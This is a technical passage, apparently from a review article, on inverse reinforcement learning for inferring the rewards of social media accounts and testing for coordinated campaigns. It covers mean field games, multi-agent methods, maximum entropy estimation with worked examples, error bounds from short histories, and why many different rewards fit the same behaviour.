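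They measured error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual shares are identical. Averaged over the day, the error was 0.0049 for the mean field game and 0.0081 for a vector autoregression, a standard method that predicts each topic's share from past shares of all the topics. The mean field game's error was thus 40% lower over the day, and it was 58% lower in the last hour. A recurrent neural network's error was more than 100 times the mean field game's, which suggests that the network's training had failed.

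These are weak baselines. The autoregression used the previous 18 hours, so each topic's equation had 270 coefficients to fit from only 336 hours of training data. Since each day has 16 recorded hours, those 18 hours included some from the previous day, when the topics were different. A comparison with the average course of the training days would have been more informative.

The predictions are also weaker evidence about the reward than they might seem. In the fitted policy, the tendency to move from one topic to another depends on the difference in their popularity, scaled by a single adjustable number, which one could fit directly to the observed moves without inferring a reward. Yang and colleagues found the highest rewards where users were concentrated on the popular topics and tended to move towards them. But given how little activity a user needed to qualify, the most popular "topic"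 in a typical hour may well have been the null one. If so, some of this apparent attraction to popular topics is just users becoming inactive for the evening. Yang and colleagues caution that linking such rewards to anything the population is really optimising "requires more empirical study".

A more basic problem is whose reward is being inferred. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that turning the game into a decision process for the whole population works only if its members cooperate fully. Otherwise the inferred reward can be wrong. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) makes the same criticism.

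Wrongly assuming that users cooperate can change the sign of an inferred reward, as a hypothetical example shows. Users choose between a trending topic and a niche one. When a share $x$ of them is on the trending topic, posting there brings each person attention worth $1-x$, because the crowd divides it. The niche topic is always worth 0.2. Users who each maximise their own reward will keep joining the trending topic until $1-x$ falls to 0.2, which puts 80% of them there. A population that maximised its average reward would stop at 40%, since every newcomer leaves less attention for the rest. If an observer sees the 80% and assumes cooperation, the only value of the niche topic that fits is −0.6, so the observer wrongly concludes that people dislike it.

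Chen and colleagues instead infer the reward of an individual who takes the crowd's behaviour as given. In tests on five numerical models and simulated battle games, their method recovered rewards better than the population-level method when the agents weren't fully cooperative. They didn't reanalyse the Twitter data, but the 406 people in Atlanta are unlikely to have been maximising the group's average reward.

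An observer could also estimate the degree of cooperation, which would be very interesting for a suspected campaign. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) adds a parameter that runs from complete selfishness to complete cooperation. In the example above, one observation of 80% isn't enough to estimate this parameter, because it fits selfish people who value the niche topic at 0.2, cooperative people who value it at −0.6, and everything in between. The paper proves that richer data can be enough under certain conditions. In its model, an observer who knows how actions change each person's situation, and sees how people respond throughout the game, can work out both their altruism and their private costs. The model is highly stylised, with quadratic costs and a single level of altruism for everyone.

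Mean field games can therefore represent a feedback loop that separate models leave out, in which each person's choice changes what everyone else sees and does. This makes them suitable for studying herding and perhaps the spontaneous growth of a hashtag, but much less suitable for covert campaigns. Twenty coordinated accounts among 406 would make up about 5% of the average, and a model that treats people as interchangeable can't represent a team in which one member writes and the rest reshare.

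### A whole population as one agent

*Examining Polarized COVID-19 Twitter Discussion Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lister, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, went further and treated everyone discussing the pandemic on Twitter as a single agent. Each of 28 weeks in 2020 is one step. The state is how sharply that week's retweet network divides into separate communities, and the action is how much tweets disagreed about wearing masks. Both are classed as low, medium or high. Lister then inferred how much the reward depended on six features of each state, three describing the pandemic (hospital admissions, deaths and cases) and three describing the network. The pandemic features got larger weights, and Lister suggests that the severity of the outbreak may have influenced polarisation more than the structure of the conversation did.

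The data can't support this model. Lister had only 28 tweets to train and test the classifier for views on masks. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 66% for a dummy classifier, so the model's "actions" are close to noise. The 28 weeks of data give at most 27 transitions from which to estimate a table with 27 entries. The model has three states, so the reward takes only three values, which aren't enough to determine six separate weights without further assumptions. Lister acknowledges the classifier's failure and calls the results preliminary.

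Even with better data, a conceptual problem would remain. The level of disagreement about masks across Twitter is the sum of many people's decisions, and nobody chooses it. Calling it an action assumes that the population behaves like one decision-maker. People's reactions to each other then become part of the agent, where the model can't represent them, and the environment is mainly the pandemic. A model like this could summarise how polarisation changes from week to week, which models of separate accounts don't do, but it can't provide evidence of coordination because it already assumes that the population acts as one.

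Crowds can also appear purposeful without any shared intent. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) examined how Twitter users retweeted nine accounts, including those of Harvard Business Review and the Los Angeles Review of Books, over 24 hours. All nine datasets passed a test for consistency with maximising a utility function, although the users presumably had not coordinated their retweets.

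### Several agents, each with a reward

*Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* keeps the actors apart and infers a reward for each. It usually assumes that they are in equilibrium, meaning that each one's policy is the best available given what the others do. The researcher looks for a set of rewards under which nobody would gain by changing policy alone. Other people's policies then appear explicitly in the transition probabilities for agent $i$:

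$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. A separate account model estimates the left-hand side as a whole. A multi-agent model estimates the pieces on the right, so if B's incentives change, we can work out how B's behaviour will change and how that will affect A.

A multi-agent model can represent the difference between a teammate and a fan, which separate models of each account cannot. Suppose B regularly reshares A's tweets, and a third account, C, starts to reshare everything A writes. If B only wants A's hashtag to trend, B can now stop and do something else, whereas a fan who enjoys resharing A will carry on. The model can give B a reward that depends on A's success, and observations from before and after C's arrival could show whether that reward fits better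 than a simple liking for A's tweets.

Having more actors may even help to identify the rewards. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the reward splits into a part for each player's action, the opponent's behaviour may supply information that would otherwise require observing a second expert. However, online campaigns are rarely zero-sum, and the problem grows quickly with the number of accounts. Two accounts with four states and four actions each have 256 joint state-action combinations, and ten accounts have about a trillion.

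Multi-agent methods also tend to assume what we want to find out. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out, they take coordination among the agents for granted and then infer rewards. He proposes testing for it first. In his definition, a group coordinates if no member could do better without another doing worse, given the group's total budget. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) uses a similar test. Both ask whether there are numbers $u$ and positive numbers $\lambda$ that satisfy a set of inequalities, which in Krishnamurthy's version have the form

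$$u_s^i - u_t^i - \lambda_t^i\, \alpha_t \cdot (\beta_s^i - \beta_t^i) \le 0$$

for every member $i$ and every pair of times $s$ and $t$. Here $\alpha_t$ is an outside influence, such as the prices in a shop, and $\beta_t^i$ is how member $i$ responded to it.

Each inequality involves only one member, so if we can see everyone's responses in full, the group passes the test whenever each member would pass alone. Shoppers who have never met but face the same prices and spend their money sensibly would count as coordinated. Passing is therefore very little evidence of a plan, though failing is evidence against this kind of coordination.

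Tests for equilibrium have a similar weakness. Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, argue that tests designed for one agent are unsuitable when agents interact, and that testing for equilibrium alone is very weak. Krishnamurthy adds that for games in general, any data at all may pass. Both works therefore turn to "concave potential games", in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change their action, as when drivers choose among congested roads. Data can fail this test, so a pass is informative. Gharehshiran and colleagues tried it on an energy market and on a numerical example with malicious agents in a social network. To use it on a real campaign, researchers would need to measure an outside influence that varies over time and plays the role of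 prices, which a log of posts and reshares doesn't contain.

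## How is a reward computed from one account's history?

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward by repeatedly adjusting a guess. It predicts how an account with the guessed reward would behave and compares the prediction with the real account's log. It then raises the reward for actions the account took more often than predicted and lowers it for actions the account took less often. The method repeats these steps until the predicted and observed frequencies agree.

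### Solving for the policy

A perfectly rational account would always take the best action, so a single odd choice in its log would rule out almost every reward. To avoid this, the method assumes that at each step the account receives its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is the *entropy* of its policy in that state, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is 0 if the account always does the same thing and 0.69 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), the bonus lets the model treat poor choices as random mistakes.

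The best policy for an account with this bonus satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. It is a "soft" maximum of the $Q$ values, slightly above the largest, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the largest itself. The third equation gives the policy. If one action's $Q$ is higher than another's by 1, the account takes it about 2.7 times as often.

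$Q$ and $V$ each depend on the other, so a computer solves the equations by *soft value iteration*. It sets $V$ to zero, computes $Q$, uses $Q$ to compute a new $V$, and repeats. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that each pass is a contraction, which means it brings $V$ closer to the solution from any starting point.

### Adjusting the reward

The method chooses the reward that makes the log most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that the likelihood increases fastest when each reward changes in proportion to a simple difference:

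$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(s,a)} = \rho_{\text{observed}}(s,a) - \rho_{\text{predicted}}(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood, and $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the account takes action $a$ in state $s$. The method multiplies the difference by a small step size, adds the result to the reward, and solves for the policy again.

Strictly, $\rho$ is a discounted count, in which a visit at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$. This is a problem when the data are one long history. Schneider and colleagues define the observed visits as a discounted sum over the account's trajectory, and their accounts average about 3,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps would carry 90% of the weight, so the reward would mostly describe the account's behavior when it was new. Researchers can avoid this by cutting the history into many short trajectories or by using undiscounted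 long-run frequencies.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented account has two possible states: someone has just reshared one of its posts (R), or nobody has responded (N). In either state, it can post, which leads to R with probability 0.3, or stay silent, which leads to R with probability 0.1. The account posts 80% of the time in R and 40% of the time in N.

The account's chance of being in R at the next step is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is in R now, and 0.18 if it is in N. In the long run, it therefore spends 19.6% of its steps in R. It posts in 80% of those steps, so "R, post" makes up 15.7% of all steps.

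The first guess is that every reward is zero. In soft value iteration, $V$ goes from 0 to 0.69, then 1.32 and 1.88, and settles at 6.93 in both states. All of this value comes from the entropy bonus. Neither action is better, so the predicted account posts half the time and spends 20% of its steps in R.

| | Observed | Predicted | Difference | Reward moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, post | 0.157 | 0.100 | +0.057 | up |
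| R, silent | 0.039 | 0.100 | −0.061 | down |
| N, post | 0.322 | 0.400 | −0.078 | down |
| N, silent | 0.483 | 0.400 | +0.083 | up |

With a step size of 1, the differences become the new rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, an account with these rewards would post 53% of the time in R and 46% in N, which is closer to the real account in both states. After ten rounds, the prediction for N is almost exactly 40%, but the prediction for R is still below 70%. The prediction for R improves more slowly because the account is in that state less often, which makes the differences smaller. Stopping too early therefore makes the account's behaviour in rare situations look more random than it is.

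After a few hundred rounds, the predicted and observed frequencies match. The rewards are then about 0.71 for posting in R, −0.62 for silence in R, −0.27 for posting in N and 0.19 for silence in N. The reward for posting in N is negative because the method started with all rewards at zero, which predicts posting 50% of the time, and the account posts 40% of the time when nobody has responded, so the negative value does not mean that the account dislikes posting then.

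The equations above use *causal entropy*, which covers only the account's own choices. The entropy of the whole trajectory also includes the unpredictability of what other people do, and Gleave and Toyer warn that using it biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In the example, a 30% chance of a reshare is less predictable than a 10% chance, so with trajectory entropy the model would predict that an account with no rewards posts 57% of the time, simply because posting makes its future less certain. Schneider and colleagues write their objective with trajectory entropy but say they recover the policy by soft value iteration, which corresponds to causal entropy. If their code uses soft value iteration throughout, this bias doesn't arise.

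### Rewards built from features

The example gives each state-action pair its own reward. Many applications instead describe each pair by a list of features $f(s,a)$ and give each feature a weight:

$$R(s,a) = \theta^{\top} f(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \theta_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots$$

The method then adjusts the weights by comparing each feature's observed average with its predicted average. Weighting features uses fewer numbers, and they are easier to interpret. The attention-seeking account from the first example has a weight of 1 on "was just reshared" and −0.2 on "posts".

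If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy that matches their averages earns as much reward as the real account, but it may behave differently. Suppose we fit these two features to the example account, which is in R at 19.6% of steps and posts at 47.8%. The fitted model matches both averages exactly, but it posts 47.8% of the time in *both* states. Being in R brings the same reward whatever the account does there, and posting lowers the reward by the same amount and has the same effect on future reshares in either state, so the model gains nothing by posting more in one state than the other. It misses the account's most obvious habit, posting just after a reshare, because no feature represents it.

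Attaching rewards only to states has the same effect in this example. Schneider and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both define the reward this way in their main equations, although Schneider and colleagues also explain how to extend it to state-action pairs. In their Reddit encoding, a policy has 60 free probabilities, five for each of 12 states, while a reward on states has only 12 values. The inferred policy will therefore usually be a simplified version of the one obtained by counting, which may remove real habits as well as some noise.

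### Neural networks

In the "deep" version of the method, a neural network takes a description of the state and computes the reward. The difference between observed and predicted visits still drives the adjustment, but the computer has to work out how each of the network's weights affects the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{s} \big(\mu_{\text{observed}}(s) - \mu_{\text{predicted}}(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)$$

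Here $\mu(s)$ is how often the account visits state $s$, and $\theta$ now stands for all the network's weights. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives the corresponding gradient for rewards that depend on both states and actions. Gleave and Toyer point out that with non-linear rewards, the method loses one of its two justifications, the one based on matching features, but still appears to work well in practice.

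A network is useful when there are too many states to list, such as the possible images from a robot's camera, because it can assign similar rewards to similar states. This encoding of Reddit users has only 12 states. Yuan and colleagues report a network structure of 12, 3 and 3, trained for 1,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01. If this means 12 inputs followed by two layers of three units, their formula uses 48 weights to produce 12 rewards. A table with 12 entries would be simpler and at least as flexible. The network therefore probably contributes little to the result, except that its random starting weights may affect which reward it finds among those that fit the data.

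### Imitation without a reward

Schneider and colleagues also used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which learns a policy without first working out a reward. GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator receives state-action pairs and estimates the chance that each came from the real log rather than a simulated account. The other network is the simulated account's policy, which is trained to produce pairs that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

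In the worked example, the simulated account might start by posting half the time. The best possible discriminator would then give each pair a score equal to its observed frequency divided by the sum of its observed and predicted frequencies. The scores would be 0.61 for "R, post", 0.28 for "R, silent", 0.45 for "N, post" and 0.55 for "N, silent". Training makes the policy choose an action more often when its pair scores above 0.5, so the first adjustments go in the same directions as before. The directions match because the two methods are related. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same kind of optimisation problem underlies both.

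The methods differ in what they produce. GAIL produces a policy. Its discriminator ends up with no information about the account's reward, because it gives every state-action pair a score of 0.5 once the simulated account matches the real one. The policy may be enough to tell accounts apart, but we can't use it to predict what the account would do if other people began to react differently.

### Errors from short histories

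The worked example used exact long-run frequencies, but researchers have to estimate these from a log. In any state, the difference between the $Q$ values of two actions equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

For the example account in R, this difference is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A 100-step log would contain about 20 visits to R, with about four silences among them. By chance, though, the number of silences in 20 visits ranges from one to seven in 96% of cases, so the estimated difference could range from 2.94 (one silence) down to 0.62 (seven silences).

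Very short logs cause a worse problem. The shortest histories that Geissler and Feuerriegel accept contain at most ten state-action pairs. In ten steps, the example account would be in R about twice, with a 64% chance of posting both times. If it did, the observed frequency of silence in R would be zero. Since the predicted frequency is always above zero, the method would keep lowering the reward for silence until the researcher stopped it, and the final reward would depend on when that happened. A penalty on extreme rewards, such as the one Schneider and colleagues include, prevents this, but the result then depends on the strength of the penalty.

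We can calculate how much data would be enough. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after $n$ visits to a state, with confidence $\delta$,

$$\big|\log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big| \le \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha - \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \log \frac{2}{1-\delta}}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the empirical policy and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the true probability of the action. For silence in R, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.2. At 95% confidence, the formula guarantees nothing until the account has visited R 47 times. Guaranteeing an error below 0.5 takes 415 visits, or about 2,100 steps in total, and an error below 0.1 takes about 5,600 visits, or 28,500 steps. For posting in R, which is four times as common, 349 visits are enough for an error below 0.1. The formula is cautious,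 and the typical error for silence after 415 visits is only about 0.1. But it correctly shows that the rewards for things an account seldom does are the hardest to estimate. These may be the most interesting ones, such as the reward for a propaganda account's rare replies to its critics.

Estimates of the reward improve slowly with more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for rewards built from features, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of independent trajectories, so halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. They also prove that no method can do much better when actions have predictable results. A single account, however, supplies only one trajectory.

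*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies the more relevant case of one long history. Its upper limit on the squared error depends on the number of steps divided by the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long it takes for the account's present situation to stop affecting its future one. The example account has a mixing time of one step, so every step counts in full. Another account might spend half its time being reshared and half being ignored, with only a 1% chance of switching at each step. Its mixing time would be about 69 steps, so in the formula a log of 1,000 steps would count as about 14 independent observations. For a small table like this one, that figure is too pessimistic about states the account has visited often. The bigger danger is that a log of a few dozen steps might cover only one of the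 two states.

This guarantee also concerns a reward chosen by convention, not the account's actual reward. Many rewards fit the same policy, so Belomestny and colleagues pick the one with the smallest average square and show that their estimate approaches it. Rewards chosen by other conventions can be harder to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives an error bound in which errors in the policy are multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Belomestny and colleagues' choice avoids this multiplication. A researcher who reports a margin of error for a reward therefore needs to say which convention it applies to. Likewise, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops ways to estimate quantities such as the long-run value of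 a given policy, but several of these quantities can be estimated only after the reward is normalised.

Luck in other people's reactions can also affect the reward. Suppose a researcher assumes the average chances of a reshare for all accounts, and one account happens to get many more reshares. It visits R more often than the model predicts, so the method raises the rewards for being in R, even though the account did nothing differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this error disappears with unlimited data. They also analyse a version that avoids the problem by scoring only the account's choices in the situations it faced, but its optimisation is harder and may get stuck on a poor answer. Estimating the reshare chances from the account's own log also avoids the mismatch, but makes the transition probabilities noisier.

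All these results assume that the account's incentives stay the same, but an influence operation might build an audience first and campaign later. Shehab and colleagues tried to detect such changes in a simulated grid of 25 squares, where an agent's reward changed five times in 50 steps. With 200,000 trajectories, their algorithm found about one of the five changes on average. It needed 8 million to find all five every time. The test used an extremely strict confidence level, and one large change in an account's behaviour would be easier to detect. But the algorithm picks the fewest changes that fit the data, so with little data it tends to infer a constant reward. A constant reward inferred from a short log is therefore weak evidence that the account's goals never changed.

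Other uncertainties don't shrink with more data of the same kind, because the reward could change in some directions without affecting behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs confidence sets for the reward, and its proofs have to set these directions aside.

### A reward that restates the policy

Suppose we had an unlimited log and knew the example account's policy exactly. One reward that fits is the logarithm of the policy:

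$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

| | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| R, post | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| R, silent | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| N, post | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| N, silent | 0.6 | −0.51 |

We can check this with the soft Bellman equations by assuming that $V$ is zero in both states, which makes $Q$ equal to the reward. The second equation then gives $V$ = log(0.8 + 0.2) = log 1 = 0 in R and $V$ = log(0.4 + 0.6) = 0 in N, which confirms the assumption. The third equation then returns the original probabilities.

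The discount factor only multiplies $V$, which is zero, so the same four numbers fit whether the account cares only about the present or plans far ahead. The transition probabilities also only multiply $V$, so the reward would fit just as well if posting never led to a reshare. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the account expects reactions or cares about them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that if a researcher considers all rewards of this form, inferring the reward is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. For a small table of states and actions, the maximum-likelihood policy is the empirical policy, so inverse reinforcement learning can return the original counts, converted into logarithms.

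We can't detect this by testing how well the inferred policy predicts the log. Yuan and colleagues compared each user's inferred policy with 1,000 random ones and found that, for most users, the inferred policy gave the user's history a higher probability than any random policy did. This is good evidence that the policies describe the users. But no policy of this kind can make a history more likely than the empirical policy does, so the log-policy reward would do at least as well on the same test.

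The log-policy reward is negative for everything the account does, and most negative for silence after a reshare. The values are negative only because they are logarithms of probabilities less than 1, so their sign doesn't show that the account dislikes these actions. Under this reward, the account would keep posting at the same rates however other people's reactions changed, as the forgotten thank-you script would.

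## How many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

Infinitely many rewards fit any one policy, and a longer record of activity doesn't reduce the number. The log-policy reward in the last section is one of them. Others fit just as well but imply that the account dislikes posting or dislikes attention.

### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards produce a given policy. In the maximum entropy model, the log of an action's probability equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing $Q$ out in full gives

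$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

So any reward that fits the policy must have this form, where $V$ is the long-run value of each state. Conversely, we can choose *any* numbers for $V$, one per state, and the formula returns a reward that produces the same policy.

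We can check this by substituting the formula's reward into the soft Bellman equation for $V(s)$. The terms containing $\gamma$ cancel, which leaves $V(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and we get back the $V$ we chose. Cao and colleagues prove that this $V$ is the only solution for that reward, so an account with that reward would behave as observed.

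Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, which is three for the smaller Twitter encoding, four for the larger one and 12 for Reddit. One of them only adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless, but the rest can change what the reward appears to mean.

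The scale of the rewards is also a convention. Cao and colleagues multiply the entropy bonus, and therefore $\log \pi$, by a coefficient that most applied work sets to 1. Doubling this coefficient and all the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged. An account whose rewards are more spread out than another's may have stronger preferences, or may just choose less erratically.

### Why the extra terms cancel

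The terms in $V$ are an example of *potential shaping*, which means adding rewards and penalties that cancel out over time. For example, a sponsor might pay the account 10 every time it reaches the "reshared" state, but charge it one step earlier for the chance of getting there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now, so the fair charge is 9 times the probability of a reshare. The account therefore can't profit from the sponsor by trying to get reshared. Only a payment for the starting state has no matching charge, and the account can't choose where it starts.

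The example account gets a reshare with probability 0.3 when it posts and 0.1 when it stays silent. The sponsor therefore charges it 2.7 for posting and 0.9 for staying silent. Anyone who saw only the resulting table of rewards would conclude that the account strongly values reshares and dislikes posting, but it would behave as it did before the sponsor arrived.

Some adjustments to a reward leave the account's best behaviour unchanged because they cancel out over time. Ng and others showed in 1999 that they cancel in every environment if each adjustment depends on which state actually comes next. A table with one reward for each state and action contains only the average adjustment, which depends on how likely a particular audience is to respond in each way. If the audience changes, these averages become too high or too low, and the account may have a reason to change its behaviour.

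### One log, three motives

The example account posts 80% of the time after a reshare (R) and 40% of the time when nobody has responded (N). Let $V(N) = 0$ and $V(R) = v$, so that $v$ is how much better off the account is in R than in N. The formula then gives the reward for posting minus the reward for silence in each state:

$$\text{in R:}\quad \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - 0.9 \times (0.3 - 0.1)\,v = 1.386 - 0.18v$$

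$$\text{in N:}\quad \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} - 0.9 \times (0.3 - 0.1)\,v = -0.405 - 0.18v$$

Any value of $v$ fits the log. Three of them are worth comparing.

| | v = −5 | v = 0 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for posting in R | −3.87 | −0.22 | 7.08 |
| Reward for silence in R | −6.16 | −1.61 | 7.49 |
| Reward for posting in N | 0.43 | −0.92 | −3.62 |
| Reward for silence in N | −0.06 | −0.51 | −1.41 |
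| Posting rate now (R, N) | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
| Posting rate if posting no longer affected reshares (R, N) | 91%, 62% | 80%, 40% | 40%, 10% |

At $v = 0$, the account likes posting after a reshare and doesn't care what happens next. At $v = 10$, the difference in R is −0.414, so the account would rather keep quiet even after a reshare. It still posts 80% of the time because it wants reshares and posting brings more of them. At $v = -5$, the account likes posting but dislikes attention. When nobody has responded, it would rather post, and it holds back only because someone might reshare the post.

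A high reward for an action in a state therefore does not necessarily mean that the user strongly wants to take it. At $v = 10$, silence after a reshare has the highest reward of the four combinations, although it is the rarest, at 4% of steps. Luceri and colleagues interpret a high reward to mean that a user is "very motivated" to take the action in that state, while Geissler and Feuerriegel interpret it to mean that the user is likely to take it. Both interpretations are correct at $v = 0$ in this example, at least when comparing actions within a state, but neither holds for every reward that fits the behaviour.

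The value of $v$ at which the difference in R changes sign depends on the audience. Here it is 7.7, so $v = 10$ may seem extreme. But if posting raised the chance of a reshare from 0.1 to 0.6, as it did after a reshare for the account in the first section, the sign would change at about 3.1.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to use a reward for prediction. Suppose the platform changed so that the chance of a reshare was 0.1 whether the account posted or not. Depending on which reward we had picked, we would predict that the account posts more, the same amount or much less. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's decision rules change when government policy does. A model that only fits past decisions can therefore fail to predict the effects of a new policy.

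### Comparisons that hold for every reward

Some conclusions are the same whichever reward we pick.

| Comparison | Same for every reward that fits? |
|---|---|
| How often the account posts in R compared with N | Yes |
| Long-run value of posting over silence in one state | Yes: it is the log of the ratio of their probabilities |
| Immediate reward for posting over silence in one state | No, unless both actions have the same effect on what others do |
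| How much larger that difference is in R than in N | Only if posting affects others' reactions equally in both states |
| Reward for posting in R compared with posting in N | No |
| Whether the account likes being reshared | No |
| What the account would do if others reacted differently | Usually not |

In the example, posting has the same effect on reshares in both states, so $-0.18v$ appears in both differences and cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves 1.79, the logarithm of 6. The account's preference for posting over silence is therefore stronger after a reshare than when nobody has responded, though we can't tell whether it likes posting in either state.

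We can compute the 1.79 from the counts alone. The odds of posting are 4 to 1 in R and 2 to 3 in N, so the first is six times the second, and the natural log of 6 is 1.79. In general, any quantity that is the same for every reward that fits depends only on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so we could calculate it without inferring a reward. Inferring a reward tells us more only if we add other assumptions or evidence.

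Comparing accounts is also a problem because two accounts with identical policies but different audiences will generally get different rewards, even if the researcher uses the same rule to pick one for each. A difference in average rewards between trolls and other users could therefore reflect how the accounts behave, how people respond to them, or both.

### Picking one reward by convention

An estimator returns only one reward from the set. In the last section's worked example, the method returned rewards that correspond to a $v$ of about 0.3. This value depends on the starting point, because the method started with every reward at zero and its adjustments did not change the undetermined part of the reward.

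The software's starting values matter for the same reason. Luceri and colleagues used Alger's public code library, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Geissler and Feuerriegel used Luceri and colleagues' implementation. Alger's maximum entropy code starts with random weights between 0 and 1. If the four rewards in the worked example started at random values in that range, $v$ could end up anywhere between about −0.7 and 1.25. The average reward in R minus the average reward in N is $v - 0.2$, so whether the account seemed better off after a reshare would depend on the random numbers. Averaging over hundreds of accounts would remove most of this noise, but the average would still depend on the choice of starting values.

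*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two more deliberate conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Economists commonly set the reward for one action to zero in every state. If silence is that action, then $v$ is 1.10 for the example account, and posting gets a reward of 1.19 in R and −0.60 in N. This convention assumes that an account that keeps quiet is equally happy whether or not someone has just reshared it. That rules out an account that enjoys being reshared, one of the main possibilities a researcher might want to test.

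### Rewards with fewer free numbers

Researchers can also narrow the set by restricting what the reward may depend on. If the reward depends only on the state, posting and silence must have the same immediate reward. In the example, this requires both $1.386 - 0.18v = 0$ and $-0.405 - 0.18v = 0$. No value of $v$ satisfies both, so no state-only reward produces the 80% and 40%.

A state-only reward can be misleading even when one exists. If an account with the same audience posts 60% of the time, whether or not it has been reshared, the only state-only reward that fits makes being reshared worth 2.25 more than not being reshared. If the account posts 40% of the time, being reshared is worth 2.25 less. Someone who posts less than half the time because they are busy would therefore appear to dislike attention.

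Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a state-only reward exists only if a single set of state values explains every difference between the probabilities of two actions in the same state. For the Reddit encoding, this condition gives 60 equations in 12 unknowns, so most policies have no exact solution. When an exact solution exists, it is unique up to a constant if the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways.

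On Reddit, most states record the user's own latest move, so posting a disagreeing reply leads to the "disagreeing reply" state and posting an agreeing one to the "agreeing reply" state. If these transitions are the same from every state, a state-only reward implies that the odds of disagreeing rather than agreeing are also the same in every state. But Yuan and colleagues' Disagreers disagree especially when someone has disagreed with them. If that means they favour disagreement over agreement more strongly then than at other times, a state-only reward can't represent the pattern. The distinction between a user's first and later moves complicates this slightly, but not for replies to people who have already answered the user. Either the code uses a richer reward than the main equation, or the pattern comes from changes in how often these users reply at all.

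The Twitter papers state a less restrictive formula. Luceri and colleagues use two features for the state and three for the action, and Geissler and Feuerriegel use three of each. Since the reward is a weighted sum of these features, it is a state weight plus an action weight:

$$r(s,a) = w_s + u_a$$

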